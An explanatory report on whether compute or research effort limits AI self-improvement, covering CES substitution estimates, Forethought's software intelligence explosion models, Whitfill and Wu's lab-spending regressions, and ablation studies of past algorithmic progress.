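# Whether hardware or software limits AI self-improvement, and what specialised chips let outside groups test

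## What self-improvement needs, and what it means for one input to be the limit

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do research that makes later AI systems better, with or without people directing it. This is already happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Because a better system also does better research, the work forms a loop. The loop's speed depends on four inputs: human labour, the labour of AI agents (programs that use a trained model to carry out long tasks on their own), data, and compute, which is the amount of calculation that chips do. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Researchers disagree about which input holds the loop back,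 and the answer affects how quickly AI could advance and who can take part.

Many writers call this loop "recursive self-improvement", but mean different things by it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that some apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to a loop that runs without people.

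### How a better model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the network does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Labs train models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known.

An improvement starts as an idea. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same text if it was trained on the simpler pages first. This step takes only thought, by a person or an AI agent. Someone then has to write code to sort the pages, feed them to the model and record the results. AI agents now write much of this code, which also uses chips because the agents are trained models running on accelerators. The compute used to run a trained model is called inference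 compute.

Next, the lab trains one small model on the pages in their usual order and another on the sorted pages, and compares the two. Each run needs few chips and little data, so the lab can try many variants, and the limit is the judgement of whoever chooses them and interprets the results. Ideas that work are then tested in larger runs, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. At this stage the supply of chips starts to matter. A near-frontier experiment, which is a trial close in size to the largest training runs of its time, uses nearly as much compute as one of those runs. Experiment compute is all the compute used for trials, large or small.

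The final training run combines the surviving changes and produces the model the lab releases. It uses the most data and, according to Chan and colleagues, can last three months or more, while people and agents mostly watch for faults. Training compute means the compute used for this run alone. The lab then evaluates the finished model on test tasks, which uses inference compute, and people decide whether it is good and safe enough to release. Its failures supply ideas for the next round.

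Unlike the other inputs, data is not used up when labs train on it, so the shortage is of fresh data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, labs get round this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This uses chips to produce data, so a shortage of data can end up looking like a shortage of chips.

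Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, roughly 10%, went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI based these estimates on reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Even with a generous margin of error, most of the compute went to working out what to do rather than to the final runs.

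### Software progress and effective compute

"Software" in this debate covers everything except the chips: algorithms, data, code, and the way a lab organises its research. Researchers usually measure software progress by the fall in training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

Suppose a lab needed 300 units of compute a year ago to train a model that passes a certain exam, and now needs only 100 because it has better algorithms and cleaner data. Software progress over the year was threefold. The lab has also bought chips, and uses 1,200 units to train its new model, four times last year's amount. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so the new model has 3,600 units of it, the amount of compute last year's methods would have needed to produce a model as good. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, with a factor of four from chips and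 a factor of three from software.

Those figures are roughly realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, and estimates of software progress from three to ten times a year, depending on the study and how much of the training process it counts. It also reports that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

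The measure handles efficiency gains much better than new abilities. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model to hold a conversation. The change made the model far more useful, but nobody can say how many units of compute it was worth. The multiplication also assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale. But some improvements are scale-dependent, with benefits that grow with training compute, so it is hard to separate the idea's contribution from that of the chips.

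### A test for the limit

The bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input that would speed up progress most if increased, given the present amounts of the others. More of almost any other input would still help a little. We can look for the bottleneck by asking whether a lab would move faster with twice the research effort or twice the chips. The answer is research effort if finished experiments go unread while accelerators sit idle, and chips if forty good ideas are waiting for a cluster that is never free.

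Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Including the third case helps show whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes. When inputs are complements, adding one does little without the other. In a bakery with one baker per oven, extra bakers or extra ovens alone add hardly any bread, but doubling both doubles the output. Substitutes can replace each other, as a gas oven can replace an electric one. A bakery that gets half its bread from each kind of oven will bake 50% more if it doubles either kind. Research effort and compute lie somewhere between these extremes. The more easily research effort can substitute for compute, the further a growing number of AI researchers could get on a fixed stock of chips.

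There are decent arguments both ways. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, observe that a lab can replace some experiments with more thought, by choosing better experiments and designing them more carefully. The opposing argument is that someone eventually has to test the ideas in runs that use a great deal of compute. Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If an algorithm lets a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, then every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size.

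That reply works for experiments of a fixed size, but not if the experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Suppose a lab has enough compute for ten near-frontier experiments a year, and its software becomes three times as efficient. Each experiment now does three times the effective work, but so does the final run that the experiments are meant to predict, so the lab still gets ten. Better extrapolation would help. If runs at a thousandth of full size predict the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The limit to certain properties matters, because forecasting how well a known recipe will scale is easier than forecasting which of two new recipes will do better at scale.

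The doubling test has become harder to apply now that agents do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that people usually identify compute with training, and sometimes with experiments, but chips also run the AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Buying chips is therefore one way to add researchers. The test is meaningful only if "twice the research effort" refers to more or better thinking while the chips for experiments and training stay the same.

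A lab's budget is indirect evidence of how much each input matters. A lab that spends sensibly will shift money between inputs until the last dollar on each buys the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues derive from this that an input's share of research spending approximates how much a small percentage increase in that input would add to progress. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would give compute the greater weight. But that estimate predates the spread of coding agents, and they found no data on what labs spend on running agents for research.

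### Three questions that people often confuse

What limits the pace today depends on each lab's staff and chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that human code review had become a new bottleneck as agents wrote more of its code, and that its staff had far more new ideas and projects than the company had capacity to pursue. Under Amdahl's law, a general rule from computer engineering, when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall speed.

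Once AI does all the research, people will no longer be a scarce input, so the limit on its pace may be different. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. If a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens, that equals the work of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may not hold at first. With labour on anything like that scale, Anthropic expects the pace to be limited by the availability of compute and by how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. This expectation is compatible with the view that Anthropic's limit today is human attention.

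Some groups have few chips, such as universities, start-ups and non-profits without a large lab's budget. Chips are plainly the limit when these groups try to train a frontier model, whatever limits the field as a whole, but they may not be the limit for other work. Epoch AI notes that if most of a lab's spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Groups with few chips can also work on ideas that can be shown to work in small runs. When an outside group finds such an improvement, it shows that this piece of research needed few chips, but the group usually cannot check whether the improvement holds at the largest sizes.

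### From Good's argument to a software intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument makes no allowance for a shortage of hardware, and it leaves out who would manufacture the better machine, from what materials, and after how many trials.

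Good also considered hardware, and thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel". The quotation site organism.earth reprints that line from the same paper. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had discussed what such a machine would cost and imagined asking it to design a cheaper and larger successor. In that essay, he gave programming techniques more credit than better computers for speeding up the field. He also repeated R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural nets may mislead when the nets are too small. People now have the same worry about small trial runs.

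Cunningham and colleagues dispute the word "unquestionably" because the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input limits the loop. Sceptics long took that input to be hardware, since better chips need factories. Forethought responded by removing new chips from the argument. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps getting faster through software improvements made by AI, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues add a reason to expect software to move first: a lab can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, while hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

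Forethought illustrated the mechanism with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continuing that pattern forever would in theory take only eight months in total, though physical limits would intervene well before then. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before.

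The toy model leaves out the experiments that research requires, and those experiments need chips. Forethought first estimated that, in reality, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1 to 4 software doublings, where anything above 1 means acceleration. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical data come from years in which compute was growing fast, so the estimate now includes values on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues, who include both of the Forethought report's authors, still judge a software-driven explosion possible and describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They also accept Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation that AI's contribution to research is not yet large enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

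People currently hold roughly three views. On the hardware view, chips for experiments and training limit how fast AI improves, because ideas need testing at scale and many of the best ones help only at scale. If more AI researchers shared the same chips, they would soon have to wait to run their experiments.

On the software-and-process view, ideas, code, data and how the research is run limit self-improvement, because the same chips can yield much more than they do now. Progress would continue on those chips through better-chosen experiments, fewer bugs, extrapolation from small runs, and improvements to a model after its main training.

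On the mixed view, the limit moves from writing code to reviewing it, then perhaps to experiment compute, and it moves differently for different kinds of research. METR lists data, compute (for training, experiments and inference) and the narrowness of AI's research skills as things that could slow self-improvement, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Chan and colleagues think the answer for compute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and they say nobody yet has the data to settle it.

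## Estimates of how far research effort can replace compute

Economists have a standard formula for how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and both sides of the argument about compute use it. It is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research. Let K be compute, L the research effort of people and AI agents, and Y the pace of software progress, each as a multiple of its present value, so that all three equal 1 today. Then

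$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight α says how much compute matters today relative to research effort. With α = 0.5, 1% more of either input adds about 0.5% to the pace. The parameter ρ says how well one input replaces the other as their amounts move apart, and it is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, σ:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

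A negative ρ means σ is below 1, so the inputs are complements. A ρ between 0 and 1 means σ is above 1, so they are substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas formula, in which the pace is √(K × L) if the inputs have equal weights.

### A hundred times the research effort on the same chips

Suppose a lab raises its research effort a hundredfold while its chips stay fixed. If the weights are equal and ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), progress becomes about six times as fast, because 100 to the power −0.2 is about 0.40, the average of that and 1 is 0.70, and 0.70 to the power −5 is about 6. More effort pushes the L term towards zero, but the compute term stays at 0.5, so the pace can't exceed 0.5 to the power −5, or 32 times today's.

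With ρ = −0.4 (σ about 0.71), the same hundredfold rise speeds progress up 3.9 times, and the ceiling is 5.7.

| Research effort, with chips fixed | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

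The ceiling is related to Amdahl's law. At ρ = −1 with equal weights, the formula is exactly that law for a job in which only half the work speeds up. The total time can never fall below half the original, so the pace can at most double. Negative values of ρ closer to zero also impose a ceiling, but a higher one.

The ceiling depends considerably on α, the weight on compute, although Davidson treats α as less important than ρ and uses equal weights throughout. The ceiling equals α to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = −0.2, it drops from 32 with equal weights to 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds, which is roughly what the 2024 estimate of labs' salary costs would suggest.

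### The argument from factories

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in a post that Forethought quotes. If research effort and compute are complements, acceleration driven by software can last only until compute runs short, and the value of ρ determines how soon that happens. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. Epoch AI judged that, with σ that low, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

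Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from and reconstructed the argument from a ceiling on the speed of progress. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. Even with unlimited superhuman researchers, progress could then run at most about six times as fast as today (about five without the rounding). It would later slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Davidson reports that other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

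The borrowed number may not apply to AI labs, because they can run a small experiment to predict the result of a larger one. The washing-machine plant in Davidson's example has no equivalent. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't give us a better estimate.

### Davidson's replies

Some of Davidson's replies only make the manufacturing estimate less certain. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several factors of ten. Under the formula, doubling research effort raises the pace by 38% at ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling is below 6, and by 41% at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Data from twofold changes would have to be precise enough to distinguish these two cases. The reply therefore succeeds, but it helps neither side, because a high ρ would be equally hard to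 extract from such data.

Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods give higher values of ρ, and that Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling, describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms cannot make good use of extra workers at first, but later invent ways of working that suit them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This argument seems weaker, because a lab would still need compute to check that its reorganised research finds improvements that work. Davidson adds an extreme case, credited to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a vast number of AI systems reason through a neural network's arithmetic instead of running the experiment. Davidson accepts that this is infeasible. The systems would run on chips and use far more compute than the experiment they replaced.

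Other replies give reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in factories. Economic data cover only the number of workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, the manufacturing figure is wrong for AI research, because a sixfold gain exceeds its ceiling of 5.7 even without additional staff. At ρ = −0.2, the improvement in staff quality would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in their number. But these are only eight guesses about a hypothetical company. Smarter researchers would also exceed the ceiling only if the lab learned more from each experiment, since thinking faster would still leave them waiting for the chips.

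The reply that better software lets experiments run on less compute is better grounded. Davidson uses historical evidence to answer the objection that this doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of these experiments had been the limit, software progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. But a leading lab could have kept its own number of near-frontier experiments steady by adding chips as fast as it enlarged its training runs, even while the world total fell. Growth in the number of researchers could also have hidden some of the slowing effect. The historical evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with a rigid limit but consistent with a mild one.

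Davidson's last reply is that the CES formula treats research as one process, limited by its scarcest input, when a lab has several routes to better AI. The lab could extrapolate from small runs, design better experiments, build better tools around an existing model, or have models generate training data. Only one of these needs to work, so the relevant ρ is the one for the best route. But one route may bring only limited gains by itself. Cunningham and colleagues model a training process with two parts whose compute requirements add up, where AI can improve only one of them. If each part uses half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for one part at most doubles overall efficiency. They call the result a growth spurt. Some routes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

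Davidson then works in reverse, using judgements about which ceilings are believable to choose a range for ρ. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited thinking could do, such as stopping failed runs early and optimising every layer of the software, Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This leads to the preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0. The judgement is informed, but the ceiling is what is in dispute, and Davidson allows that a sceptic could accept a low one.

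Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress, in which researchers estimated that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress 40% more slowly. The CES formula with equal weights predicts a much larger loss, 68% at ρ = 0 and 72% at ρ = −0.2. A 40% loss under Cobb–Douglas requires a weight on compute of only about 0.22, whereas labs' spending suggests about 0.67. Researchers may underestimate how much their small experiments depend on their colleagues' large runs, or labs may spend more on chips than research alone would justify. Nobody has estimated this weight much more precisely than ρ.

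### The 10–40% estimate

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. An explosion here means that effective compute for training grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no additional hardware. Forethought's later paper puts the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, so this would be about five years of progress in one.

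Davidson expects any bottleneck to appear late, arguing that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until research effort has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table above, a thousandfold increase already gives a pace of 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 32 when ρ is 0, a roughly threefold difference.

The later paper, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. Both figures assume that AI has fully automated AI research, that people don't delay the explosion, and that σ equals 1, which means there is no ceiling. The simulation begins with AI systems that replace each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. This speeds up software progress by a factor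 of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. If the manufacturing value of ρ were correct, no amount of labour could produce that median speed-up.

### Estimating σ from what AI labs buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the factory figure with one from AI labs. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and they estimate σ from the size of that shift. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with σ = 1 doubles its compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. With σ = 2.58, it would buy six times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0, it would buy no more per researcher, because extra compute is no use to it without extra people.

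In symbols,

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Plot the left side against the logarithm of the price ratio, fit a straight line, and its slope is the estimate of σ.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Google's DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years (a firm-year is one lab in one year), although these dates add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For compute prices, they used cloud rental rates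 for the chips each lab was probably using. They took training compute from Epoch AI's database of models. They had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every lab in every year.

With research compute measured in FLOP, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That would make research effort and compute strong substitutes. In the CES formula with equal weights, a hundredfold rise in research effort would speed up progress about 35 times on the same chips, with no ceiling on the speedup from further increases.

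They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The fraction is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could support. The extrapolation factor, x, accounts for learning from smaller runs, and is 1,000 if runs at a thousandth of full size are enough. The regression now includes training compute as well as prices, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

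The value of x does not affect either estimate as long as it stays constant, because the logarithm turns it into part of the constant term. It would matter if x rose, for example because AI systems became better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. A lab could then run more near-frontier experiments with the same chips.

### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

For example, suppose that over a few years the price of a FLOP halves, wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a lab quadruples both its largest training run and its total research compute. If we measure compute in FLOP, its price halved and the lab bought four times as much, so σ is 2. If we measure it in near-frontier experiments, each experiment now needs four times as many FLOP at half the price, so it costs twice as much. The lab still runs the same number of experiments, so σ is 0.

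This is roughly what happened in the real data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew faster than the price fell.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, which instead fell to near zero. That test is weaker than it looks, because research compute in this dataset is training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. Cancelling it leaves a regression of staff numbers on prices and training compute. The near-zero estimate therefore means that staff numbers, for a given amount of training compute, hardly varied with the relative price of labour. It provides no independent information about how many experiments the labs ran, because the one-third assumption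 fixes that number in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

They also repeated both regressions in other ways:

| Version of the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
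| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, with substitutes in the first column and complements in the second, but the first column doesn't fully support this. One of its estimates, a σ of 0.89, is below 1, which indicates complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be on either side of 1. The estimates in the second column are all well below 1, though the shared term probably contributes to this.

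The last row deals with a different possible bias. If researchers became more productive, labs might have both paid them more and given them more compute, which would look like a response to prices in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used general wage levels where each lab is based, which affect what a lab has to pay but should have little to do with how it does research. The estimates barely changed.

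Both versions also treat all labour as alike, so they cannot capture the gain from smarter researchers that Davidson considers important.

### When growth becomes explosive

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, and let F be the combined research effort that the CES formula produces from compute and labour. Algorithms improve at the rate

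$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

Here θ is a constant for overall productivity. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress: below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and reflects the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A. If γ is the weight on compute, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

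- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ equals 1
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1

The last condition is the strictest because fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, so extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. Growth can then explode only if past progress makes new progress easier by enough to cause the explosion on its own. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

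The median assumptions in Forethought's later paper correspond to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights. The three sums are then 1.35, 1.05 and 0.75. So under the same view of how hard ideas are to find, the condition for an explosion is met comfortably, met narrowly or not met, depending on σ. If the weight on compute is two thirds instead, the middle sum falls to 0.95 and the explosion fizzles out.

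The condition for σ below 1 assumes that better algorithms do nothing for experiments. If they reduce the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as the compute needed to run AI researchers, both inputs to F, and therefore F itself, grow in proportion to A. The ceiling then disappears, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever σ is. This is the mathematical form of Davidson's reply that experiments can become less compute-intensive. It works if experiments of a fixed size are enough, but not if they have to be near-frontier experiments, where the gain cancels. The size of the experiments needed could therefore matter more than the exact value of σ.

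### How much compute goes on experiments

The one-third assumption comes from a report in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training in 2024. Epoch AI started from the same figures when it estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the figure. It did not rely on OpenAI's division between research and training, because nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates the two. For the final run of GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days.

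On that estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed it spent only a third as much on the former as on the latter, a 27-fold difference. The gap is probably partly because "training" in OpenAI's accounts includes many runs that never became products, whereas Whitfill and Wu's data covers the training compute of known models.

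If the ratio had been nine for every lab in every year, the mistake would be harmless, because the constant term would absorb a constant multiple just as it absorbs x. A ratio that changed over time is a much bigger problem. If it rose from one to nine between 2016 and 2024, for example, the labs' capacity for near-frontier experiments would have grown ninefold, but the second regression would have treated it as constant.

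No published series yet shows whether this happened, but there are more labs to compare. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Wu also co-authored the σ estimates. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. For every dollar spent on final runs, the companies spent about $3.40, $7.10 and $9.40 respectively on other R&D compute. The ratio therefore varies almost threefold between three companies in roughly the same period, and is nowhere near a third at any of them. The regressions allow for fixed differences between labs, so this variation is not a problem for them by itself, but it makes it harder to believe that the ratio stayed constant for ten years.

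The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured dollars, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

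A large budget for exploration shows that labs think it is worth paying for, but no lab has published a breakdown, so it is unclear whether they spend the money on near-frontier experiments. Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier can save on exploration by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

### Evidence since 2025

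In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the 2025 estimates of σ as inconclusive and offered no replacement. They say it remains unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute. They would most like to see a trial inside a lab that gives teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compares what the teams achieve. They cite no lab that has run such a trial. It would be expensive, though using AI agents for the labour would make it cheaper.

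In the meantime, they estimated the current strength of the feedback loop, which does not require a value for σ. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Software efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year, so they took the return to research effort to be about 1. They combined this with the historical relationship between compute and capability, and calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

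Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% a point, compounded. They base this on Anthropic staff's reports that AI made them four times as productive and on the 16 points Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return even lower, but they also see signs that the return is rising. How long it can keep rising depends on σ. If compute and research effort are complements, each further point of capability will add less once AI labour has outgrown the chips available for experiments.

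## Whether past software progress came from ideas or from larger training runs

Cunningham and colleagues treat software progress as the product of research effort, but larger training runs may have produced much of it. Suppose a design from 2017 gives an advantage that grows with the size of the training run. Even if researchers discover nothing new, measured efficiency then rises each year as labs buy more chips, and it stops rising when the training runs stop growing.

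Many calculations about self-improvement start from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency had grown nearly threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain over that period at about 22,000-fold and tried to identify which inventions produced it.

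### Putting old parts into a small model

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. They replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. If the old version needs twice as much compute as the new one, the new component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

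No single component came close to explaining a factor of 22,000. The older training method, SGD, needed 1.87 times as much compute as its modern replacement, AdamW. Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer gave a gain of the same size. This step keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. A newer way of encoding word order reduced compute by a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function by 1.17, while changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

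The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from four of the changes multiply to 3.43, but a Transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. Even after the team added other researchers' estimates for innovations it couldn't test at this size, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

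### Two changes that pay off more in larger runs

They then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and, for comparison, LSTMs of similar size. The LSTM is the older design, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

At the loss a Transformer reaches with 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At the loss a Transformer reaches with about 3×10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. (A later revision of the paper changes these figures to 7.9 and 29.) For each design they fitted a curve of the form

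$$L = 1.9 + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where L is loss, C is training compute and a is a constant. The 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α says how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, and it came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its lead over the LSTM by about 2.4. A Transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

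The other large gain came from correcting how labs divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into the model. Under their rule, ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally. The earlier rule wasted more of the compute in larger runs. Using a formula they derive, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 times at 10^22 and 7 times at 10^23.

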